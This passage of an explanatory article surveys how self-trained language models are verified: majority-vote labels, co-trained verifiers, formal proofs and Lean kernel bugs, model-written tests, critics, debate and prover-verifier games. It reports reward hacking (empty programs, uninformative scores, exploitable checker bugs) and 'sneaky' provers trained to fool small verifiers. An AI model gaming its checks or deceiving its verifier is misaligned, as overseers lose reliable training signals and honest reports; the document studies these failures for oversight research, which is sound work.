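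In one experiment with a small Qwen model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80% under majority voting. The majority answer stayed correct for only about 70% of problems. Discarding problems on which few attempts agreed helped at first, but this filter removed fewer and fewer problems as the model became more consistent.

CoVerRL adds a check by the same model in a second role:

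1. The model attempts a problem 32 times and takes the most common answer as the provisional label.
2. In its verifier role, it reads up to eight solutions that reached this answer. The system uses the problem for training only if the verifier accepts more than half of them.
3. The verifier trains on these solutions with the label "correct" and on an equal number of checks of a solution with the least common answer, with the label "incorrect".
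4. When the verifier rejects a solution, the model tries to revise it, and earns reward if the revision matches the provisional label.

These labels can be wrong. When most attempts make the same mistake, their answer is labelled "correct". The method relies on the majority answer usually being right and the rarest usually being wrong. If so, the verifier can learn general signs of good and bad reasoning, and may recognise a bad argument even when most attempts make it.

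Retraining helped, but the verifier still accepted about half of the wrong samples. Its error detection rate rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it continued to reject only about 5% of correct samples, which raised Youden's J from 0.17 to 0.45. The share of problems with a correct provisional label rose from 75% to 88%, and more than 90% of rewards stayed correct.

Pan and colleagues also report that the Qwen model's accuracy at judging its own answers on MATH500 rose from 55.8% to 81.2%. This gain is harder to interpret because the model's answers also improved. A verifier that accepted every answer would have scored 53.5% before training and 69.0% after, since those were the shares of answers that were correct. Testing on a fixed set of solutions that the model didn't write avoids this problem, and on one such benchmark, scores rose by about 10 points for each of the three models tested.

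Using equal numbers of correct and incorrect labels was important. When Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an earlier training method that didn't balance the labels, the verifier rejected almost everything and the generator's accuracy collapsed. Even the balanced version has been tested only briefly, for two passes over the MATH problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse on that dataset only after more than two passes, although with a different model.

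### Frozen and updated verifiers

Pan and colleagues also removed parts of CoVerRL one at a time. The table shows their results for the small Qwen model, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Training | First attempt | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 27.1% |
| Majority vote alone | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| CoVerRL with frozen verifier | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| CoVerRL without filtering | 34.6% | 36.8% |
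| Full CoVerRL | 36.9% | 38.7% |

With a frozen verifier, CoVerRL barely outperformed majority voting alone. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found an even larger difference with a related method. If at least 60% of the model's attempts agree, the method uses the majority answer as the label and trains the verifier on the problem. If fewer than 40% agree, the verifier chooses the label from the leading candidates. Between these thresholds, the method uses the majority answer without a check.

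On the 2025 AIME, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 18.2% of problems per attempt when trained with an updated verifier and 9.8% with a frozen one. Given 16 attempts, it solved 47.0% of problems at least once with the updated verifier and 28.8% with the frozen one. The updated verifier's error rate fell during training, while the frozen verifier's rose above 35%, which is close to a direct observation of a verifier falling behind its generator.

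However, neither comparison isolates that effect. Both methods use the same model as generator and verifier, so freezing the verifier also removes the model's practice at verification. In the *Learning to Self-Verify* experiments, this practice alone improved problem-solving about as much as training to solve problems did. CoVerRL's results also suggest that the practice helps, because a version that keeps it but doesn't use the verifier to remove doubtful problems still beats the frozen version.

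Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *V1*. They trained a model to write code and to compare pairs of programs, using known tests to determine which programs were correct. One version practised comparing programs it had just written, while the other used programs the model had written before training began. Both had reliable labels, but the version that used current programs did better on all three coding benchmarks. A verifier therefore seems to benefit from seeing the generator's latest mistakes, beyond what it gains from more training.

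Training both roles together created two new ways to earn reward without improving. The verifier could give every program a middling score, which avoided large errors but didn't distinguish better programs from worse ones. Singh and colleagues stopped this by rewarding a score only if it was close to the right extreme. The generator could also write empty programs, which the verifier easily recognised as wrong, so the model earned reward for judging them. The researchers therefore trained the verifier only on pairs in which the tests had already identified at least one correct program.

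## Letting the generator propose how its work is checked

Retraining helps a verifier catch up after the generator improves. Another approach is to have the generator help check its own work. A model that gets better at solving problems may also get better at supplying evidence that its solutions are right, and then the verifier may not need to improve much.

How well a generator can propose its own checks depends on how much those checks rely on the generator. Some evidence can establish whether an answer is correct regardless of who produced the evidence. But a test that a model writes for its own code is only as good as the model's understanding of the task.

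### Answers that come with evidence

A certifying algorithm returns its answer with a certificate, evidence that a much simpler program can check. Suppose a teacher wants to split five children into two teams so that no two who quarrel are on the same team. Ana quarrels with Ben, Ben with Cal, Cal with Dee, Dee with Eva, and Eva with Ana. A program reports that no split works. The teacher could confirm this by trying all 32 splits, but with 50 children there would be about a quadrillion.

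The certificate in this case is the circle of quarrels. Children around the circle have to alternate between the teams: Ana red, Ben blue, Cal red, Dee blue, Eva red. But Eva and Ana quarrel, and both are red. The same happens in any circle with an odd number of children, so the checker only has to confirm that the number is odd and that every quarrel in the circle is real. When a split does exist, the split is the certificate, and the checker confirms that no two children on the same team quarrel.

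The program can always produce one of the two certificates. It puts one child on the red team, everyone that child quarrels with on the blue team, everyone they quarrel with on the red team, and so on. It then starts again with any children it hasn't reached. If two quarrelling children end up on the same team, the program traces both back to where their chains of quarrels meet, which gives an odd circle. Computer scientists call this problem two-colouring a graph.

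A correct checker of this kind accepts no wrong answers, however capable the generator is, so its false positive rate is 0 and Youden's J equals its true positive rate. It also rejects correct answers that lack a valid certificate, which gives the generator an incentive to make its work easy to check.

Many problems have no convenient certificate, though. With three teams instead of two, a successful split is still easy to check, but nobody knows of a short certificate that works for every class where no such split exists.

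### A small checker for very large proofs

A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical theorem. In Lean, a statement is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns the pair in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every proof by working out the expression's type using fixed rules and comparing it with the statement. This check doesn't require a method for finding proofs.

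In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs of a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. There are fast ways to compute the determinant of a large matrix. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix by addition and multiplication takes at least about

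$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

steps, for some positive constant $c$. Any power of $n$ can be written as $n^k = e^{k \log n}$, so this number eventually exceeds every power of $n$. OpenAI's proof gives the slightly weaker exponent 5/4.

Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proof and the paper and translated the proof into Lean, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026). Anthropic's Lean code runs to 73,000 lines and OpenAI's to 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). No mathematician had worked through the proofs by hand when the companies released them, but Aaronson considers them certified well beyond the standard journals normally demand.

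The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released the same month, is far longer, at 17 million lines. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 197 days. A separately written kernel called nanoda accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

A stronger generator also makes this verifier useful for more of mathematics, because a kernel can check only formal proofs, and writing them used to be the obstacle. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

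As proofs get longer, the kernel may need to be faster, but it doesn't need to be more sophisticated. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He warns that the current way of rechecking proofs with separate kernels won't scale to that size.

### Getting the statement right

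The kernel still can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example states that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

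Mismatches also occur in published work. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code in a large collection of mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. But a training run that rewarded any Lean file the kernel accepts would have given full reward to all the mismatched files.

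Some statements are also hard to read. The AI company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, nobody is known to claim that they have checked them all carefully. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof is good evidence against mistakes that make a statement false, like the one in the Fermat example, but weaker evidence against mistakes that make it easier to prove.

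In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof it accompanies. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this is a worst-case result and doesn't show how often translations go wrong. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true whichever argument the Lean code follows. But the mismatch matters to anyone who relies on the written argument, or who rewards a model for it because the Lean version passed.

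One safeguard is to settle what must be proved before the generator starts proving it. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, did this when they used AI to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. One agent wrote the specification under human guidance. Other agents then wrote the proofs, which counted only if Lean's kernel checked them against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are still a lot to read, and they have to describe both what security means and how the processor behaves.

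The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to settle because experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers put that statement in a separate file. Two independent tools then confirmed that the AI-written code had proved exactly that statement.

### Bugs in the checker

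In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof only because of a bug in the kernel. An older version of the checker nanoda also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug that had been fixed shortly before. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after someone traced the problem to the kernel.

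A bug like this would be especially dangerous in self-training because it lets a proof derive a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick would earn the reward on every problem. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the keyword "python" likewise earned the reward on every problem, and the models' accuracy collapsed. The danger is theoretical so far, as Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

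The usual protection is to check each proof with several independently written kernels. After the Collatz case, Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, objected that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. Better evidence for independent checkers came within days, when a researcher at OpenAI used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel and found several. According to de Moura, nanoda, one such checker, caught all of them.

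AI has since helped build a more reliable checker. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel, con-leche, and a formal proof that it is consistent, meaning it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but other kernels can check the same proof. The consistency proof also assumes that standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate the kernel into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions, and both accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

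### Tests that a model writes for its own code

Most software has no formal specification, so a model that wants to check its program usually has to write tests. Code-A1 and ATGen train the test writer as an opponent of the code. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead trained one model to use tests to improve its own work. In each round, the model writes a program and some tests, a Python interpreter runs them, and the model reads the results before it tries again.

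The reward has three parts:

- **Final program:** 1 point for following the required format, or −1 for not doing so, plus five times the share of the dataset's tests that the last program passes. This counts towards everything the model wrote.
- **Each program:** the share of the dataset's tests that it passes or, from the second program on, the improvement over the previous one.
- **Each set of tests:** the share that a reference solution passes, plus the improvement in the next program.

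Suppose the first program passes 60% of the dataset's tests. The model then writes five tests, four of them valid, and uses them to produce a second program that passes all of the dataset's tests. The first program earns 0.6, the model's tests earn 1.2 (0.8 for validity and 0.4 for the improvement), and the second program earns 0.4. Each also gets 6 points for the final result. Five valid but easy tests that led to no improvement would earn 1.0, plus only 4 points for the final result. The reward therefore favors tests that expose bugs in the model's program, even though the validity reward is the same for easy and hard tests.

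The reward for valid tests doesn't count towards the program that came before them. Jin and colleagues warn that without this restriction, the model could write trivial code to earn that reward.

The generator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already been trained on mathematics. It was trained with at most three rounds per problem but could use up to 25 in the evaluation. The table shows its accuracy on LiveCodeBench.

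| Training | Rounds allowed | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training on code | 1 | 31.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 | 32.8% |
| ReVeal | 1 | 34.8% |
| ReVeal | 3 | 36.7% |
| ReVeal | 25 | 38.7% |

ReVeal finishes 5.9 points ahead of ordinary reinforcement learning, and it was 2.0 points ahead before the model revised anything. The first two revisions added 1.9 points, and the next 22 rounds together added about the same. Revision didn't turn any correct program into a wrong one. But when Jin and colleagues rewarded only the final result, the model broke some correct programs, and with eight rounds it reached 36.1% instead of 37.7%.

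During training, the share of tests with correct expected outputs rose from about 50% to nearly 88%. The reference solution was also used to remove invalid tests before the model received any results. The evaluation had no reference solution, so the remaining invalid tests ran along with the valid ones.

Random mistakes in those tests may do little harm, because a good program would fail only an occasional test and the model could work out why. A misunderstanding shared by the code and the tests is worse, as it is in Sol-Ver. If the task asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list and the model overlooks the word "distinct", its program and its test will both give 5 for [5, 5, 3], where the right answer is 3. Running the program shows only what it does, not what the task required, so 25 rounds would be no more likely to expose the error than one. Training with reference solutions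 probably makes such misreadings rarer, but it can't reveal the ones that remain on a new problem.

### A critic that names the likeliest fault

An output with many parts can go wrong in many places, and checking all of them takes a lot of work. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to pick the place most likely to be wrong. The critic, which starts as a copy of the generator, reads the generator's output and names one possible fault, such as a false date in a biography or an input that a program can't handle. An external validator then checks only that point. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

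A single check can be enough because one fault makes the whole output wrong. Let $R(c)$ be 1 if the output meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. The output is correct only if it meets every requirement, so its score is

$$\prod_c R(c) = \min_c R(c).$$

A perfect critic would always find the requirement with the lowest score. If one of the 20 facts in a biography is false, checking one fact at random finds the mistake 5% of the time, and checking every fact takes 20 checks. A perfect critic would pick out the false fact, so only one check would be needed.

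In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the validator looked up the disputed facts in Wikipedia. Before training, 65.3% of the model's facts were correct. Training with the critic raised the share to 88.9% and used about 77,000 checks. An earlier method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with about 439,000 checks.

The saving looked even larger for code. Wu and colleagues ran 192,000 tests in training, while a method that used the dataset's own tests ran 7.86 million. Their model still scored slightly higher on average across several benchmarks, 56.6 against 55.9. But most of the saving came from training on fewer problems, 2,000 instead of about 22,000. They ran roughly 96 tests per problem, compared with 357 for the other method.

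To find out which parts of the method matter, Wu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B with a critic that never changed and, separately, with a validator that gave random verdicts.

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
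| Updated critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The random validator made the model slightly worse, so the critic doesn't help without a reliable way to check the errors it flags. Training with the frozen critic produced the highest share of correct facts, but the biographies contained fewer correct facts than before training because the generator had learned to write less. With the updated critic, the generator wrote more correct facts and far fewer wrong ones.

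When the generator wrote code, the frozen critic also fell behind the generator it was helping to train. The share of its tests that exposed real bugs dropped from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds of training, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. But this had little effect on the generator, whose accuracy on the HumanEval benchmark was 93.3% with the updated critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of about two problems.

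Because the critic and the generator start as the same model, they may share factual errors. If both have the same wrong birth year for a scientist, the critic won't flag it, so the validator never looks it up. Checking every fact would find the mistake.

### Checks chosen because they are easy to pass

Rewarding a generator for passing checks it proposes encourages it to propose easy ones, such as [7] → 7 for the `largest` function that fails on negative lists. ReVeal avoids this in training by scoring programs with the dataset's tests. But Jin and colleagues suggest training the model further on the new solutions it finds during long runs. If the model's own tests were used to select those solutions, easy tests would let more wrong programs into the training data.

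RLAC rewards a proposed check only when it finds a fault, so a test like [7] → 7, which exposes none, earns nothing. This requires separate rewards for generating the work and proposing checks, as in Code-A1, and a validator that can confirm the fault. When a critic finds nothing, the work may be correct or the critic may have a blind spot.

Another party can also choose among the proposals, as people did when they approved the specification for Signal. A developer could run a model's proposed tests on programs with known bugs and keep the tests that catch them. This would discard [7] → 7 if one of the known bugs involved negative numbers. But choosing can't add a check that wasn't proposed, so if none of the proposed tests contains a negative number, the bug in `largest` goes undetected whichever tests the developer picks.

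Certificates and formal proofs avoid the conflict of interest, provided that the checker works and someone other than the generator has fixed the statement to be proved. For example, if people can be split into two groups with no quarrels inside either, the checker will reject any odd circle of quarrels the generator offers as proof that they can't. Such checks are hard to find for ordinary work. Wikipedia can settle whether a date in a biography is right, but no certificate shows that the biography hasn't left out something important.

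## Whether a verifier weaker than the generator can stay reliable

A proof checker could never find the proofs it checks, but unless it has bugs, a more capable generator is no better at getting an invalid proof past it. Most verifiers for self-training, though, are language models or people, and the gap in ability between them and the generator may keep growing. Whether they can stay reliable depends partly on what they lack.

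### What "weaker" can mean

A verifier can have less information than the generator, like someone answering questions about a story they haven't read. The generator can supply the missing evidence, but it can also choose what to leave out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which judges heard from a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. These judges were less accurate than judges who heard both sides, and many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

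A verifier can also be weaker by being much smaller than the generator. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined verdicts of 33 much larger verifiers. It kept about 98% of their combined performance at choosing among answers from a 70-billion-parameter generator. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the result shows only that a small model can learn a narrow checking task from stronger ones.

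A verifier that is worse than the generator at solving a problem may still judge the generator's answers reliably, because models can recognise facts they can't yet recall. Davidson and colleagues add that a model can prefer a stronger model's work to its own without being able to match it.

A verifier that overlooks a flaw may still recognise it when someone points it out. Most proposals for helping weak verifiers rely on this, so they can't help with a flaw that the verifier wouldn't recognise even after it was pointed out.

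### Questions that expose a stronger prover

Suppose a colour-blind verifier has two balls that are identical except perhaps in colour, and a prover says that their colours differ. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

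Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. It has to be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with small probability. Completeness is like a high true positive rate, and soundness is like a low false positive rate. But soundness is a much stronger guarantee than a low error rate on a sample of answers, because it has to hold against every possible prover, including one that has learned how the verifier behaves.

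A verifier can also use questions to check calculations it could never finish. Take the formula $g(x,y) = x + 2xy + 3y$, where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 3, 1 and 6, which add up to 10, but a dishonest prover claims the total is 12. The verifier asks for a formula in $x$ alone that gives the total over both values of $y$. The true formula is $4x + 3$, but its values at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ add up to 10, which would expose the lie. The prover therefore sends $6x + 3$, whose values add up to 12.

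The verifier now picks a random number for $x$, say 5. The prover's formula gives 33, but $g(5,0) + g(5,1) = 5 + 18 = 23$. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a false formula almost always fails this check when the number is picked at random from a large range.

With 50 variables, the sum has about a quadrillion values, but the verifier needs only 50 rounds of questions. Each round fixes one more variable at a random number, and a lie in one round almost always forces another in the next. At the end, the verifier evaluates the original formula once. In 1990, Adi Shamir used this method to prove that a verifier with limited time can check answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. In both cases, "limited" means growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

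The method works only if the claim translates exactly into a formula and the verifier calculates without mistakes. No such formula exists for whether an essay is misleading or whether a program does what its user wanted.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a limited judge to decide such questions. Two models argue for opposing answers, and the judge decides which one wins.

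Suppose one debater misstates the total of a ledger with a million entries. The opponent disputes it, so the first debater has to give a total for each half. If these two totals add up to the false one, at least one of them is false too. The opponent picks a half with a false total, and the first debater has to divide it again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single entry, which the judge can look up.

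According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues proved that with optimal play, debate lets a judge with limited time answer any question in PSPACE. Interactive proofs cover the same class, but debate doesn't need to turn the question into a formula. The judge only has to settle the last small disagreement, which can be about anything.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and another says that one function returns the wrong value. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the code.

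### Flaws that neither debater can find

The opponent in the ledger debate has to know which half is wrong. In an obfuscated argument, the opponent may know that a flaw exists but have no practical way to find it. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor. A quick test tells Bob that the number isn't prime, so at least one of her 1,000 claims must be false. But the test doesn't reveal a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one. If Bob has to choose a claim to dispute, he will probably choose a true one and lose. Alice doesn't have to know which claim is false either. In this case Bob could show the judge the quick test, but many questions have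 no such test.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

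Bob could give each of Alice's 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. These probabilities imply that about one claim is false, which is enough to reject her conclusion. To win, Alice would have to show that one of the probabilities is clearly wrong, which she can't do.

But Bob can do the same if the number really is prime. Alice's claims are then all true, but she can only object that 99.9% should have been 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such an argument unstable, because tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts can overturn the conclusion. Their protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that holds up under such changes. For example, a program could have enough tests that doubts about any one of them don't overturn the case for it.

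They prove that an honest prover can win if the argument is stable. They also prove that an honest estimator with a comparable amount of computation can win on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, and three of the authors found and fixed it.

These results show how well the game can be played, but not that training will produce models that play it well. They still rely on people to judge the smallest claims correctly.

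### Weak judges of stronger models

Early experiments on debate often gave the judge less information than the debaters, for example by hiding the story the questions were about. Debate helped in some of these experiments, partly because the debaters quoted useful passages. When the judge could see everything, the gains were smaller or disappeared. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see the whole problem and the proposed answer but were worse at solving the problems.

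In their version of debate, one copy of the stronger model proposes an answer and argues for it, and another copy says whether it agrees and why. The weaker judge then decides whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge hears only from the proposer. The table shows how debate changed the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

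| Debaters | Judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |

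The changes for gpt-oss and the smaller Qwen pair were too small to distinguish from chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant.

The difference in solving ability was almost the same for the larger Qwen pair (8.5 points) and the gpt-oss pair (8.7 points), but only the Qwen judge clearly gained, so this difference alone doesn't explain which judges benefited. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked what the critic said. With no critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, because the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule.

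Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. That would be valuable in training, but this experiment didn't train anything on the verdicts. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument added nothing. The results therefore provide little evidence about the step-by-step narrowing of a dispute that the theory of debate depends on.

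The judges that benefited also ended up about as accurate as the critic, so they were in effect relying on its ability. They would probably have done badly if the critic had shared the proposer's mistakes or tried to mislead them.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two small judges on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two stronger models disagreed and exactly one was right. It compared debate with a cooperative method in which the stronger models look for the source of their disagreement and can change their answers.

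| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Cooperative method | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better adviser | 64.6% |

Picking one of the two answers at random would have been right 50% of the time, so on average debate did not help these judges decide whom to believe. The cooperative method did better, but the judge played almost no part in it. The advisers agreed on 607 questions, and the judge adopted their answer on 605 of them, almost always accepting it even when it was wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, but a verifier would need to check that.

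### Learning to check while the generator adapts

A weak verifier can learn from its mistakes instead of hearing an argument. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a verifier that reads solutions step by step while the generator reacts to its verdicts. After each verdict, an expert shows the verifier the first wrong step, if there was one.

Suppose the verifier starts with 1,024 possible checking rules, one of which is always right. If it follows the majority of the remaining rules, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. But some of those mistakes may be accepting wrong steps.

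A verifier that must never accept a wrong step can accept a step only when all the remaining rules agree that it is correct. It therefore rejects many correct steps, and each of these mistakes may eliminate only one rule, so in the worst case it makes 1,023 mistakes. If it may accept a single wrong step in all of its training, the maximum drops to 44 mistakes in total.

These limits hold for any sequence of solutions, even one designed to fool the verifier. They would therefore still hold as the generator improved, provided the expert could still identify the errors.

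Balcan and colleagues also show how such a verifier can help a weak generator. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. Alone, it completes a correct solution about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to 10 tries at each step, it would succeed 98% of the time. If the system runs out of tries at a step, it answers "I don't know".

The verifier has to learn from situations its own mistakes create. Balcan and colleagues describe a generator that proposes a particular wrong step only after the verifier has rejected a correct one. Recordings of a perfect verifier would never include that wrong step, so a verifier trained only on them wouldn't learn to reject it.

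The theory allows a verifier that can't solve the problems itself, but it assumes that one of the rules the verifier can learn is perfect, which excludes permanent blind spots. The verifier also needs an expert during training. A set of correct solutions can replace the expert, but only if it includes every acceptable way of solving each problem. The result about improving a generator allows the generator's answers to depend on the verifier's feedback but assumes that its parameters stay fixed, whereas self-training changes them.

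### Small verifiers against deceptive provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, had already trained small verifiers against a much larger generator at OpenAI. The generator, which they call the prover, solved school-level mathematics problems with known answers. Each round of training had two stages:

1. A small verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. They came from the original prover and, after the first round, from the provers of earlier rounds.
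2. The prover trained against this verifier in two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that did.

Both models then returned to their starting state, and the next verifier trained on a mixture that included the latest prover's solutions. Only this mixture changed from round to round.

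The reward depended on how far the verifier's score was above the average for the same problem and role. A solution scoring 0.8 above average earned the helpful prover 0.8 if it was correct and −0.8 if it was wrong. The signs were reversed for the sneaky prover. Any solution scoring below average earned −1. Another version of the reward, which put correctness before persuasion, worked less well. The researchers suspect that the two roles developed recognisably different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

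In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. To test the verifiers further, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers with three kinds of reward. After the first round, none could, within 8,000 steps, fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three until the fifth round.

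The training worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000 it was unstable, and the prover became weak and hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust either. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain the failures at both extremes.

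Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover had trained only to get the right answer, its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. Solutions from the helpful prover stayed as easy to judge as those from before training, and many more of them were correct. But this prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a difference they call a legibility tax. They suggest that one model could solve the problem freely and another rewrite the solution for the reader, which might avoid some of the loss in accuracy.

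People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes over the rounds, but this comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The evidence that training a prover for a small verifier helps people is therefore strongest for solutions from a helpful prover.

SPC later applied this kind of contest to single steps instead of whole solutions, and *Verify to Amplify* added limits on how many mistakes a learning verifier can make. All three need a reliable source of correct verdicts during training. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained to write checkable solutions will also do so on problems without known answers, but they didn't test this.

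### Combining many weak verifiers

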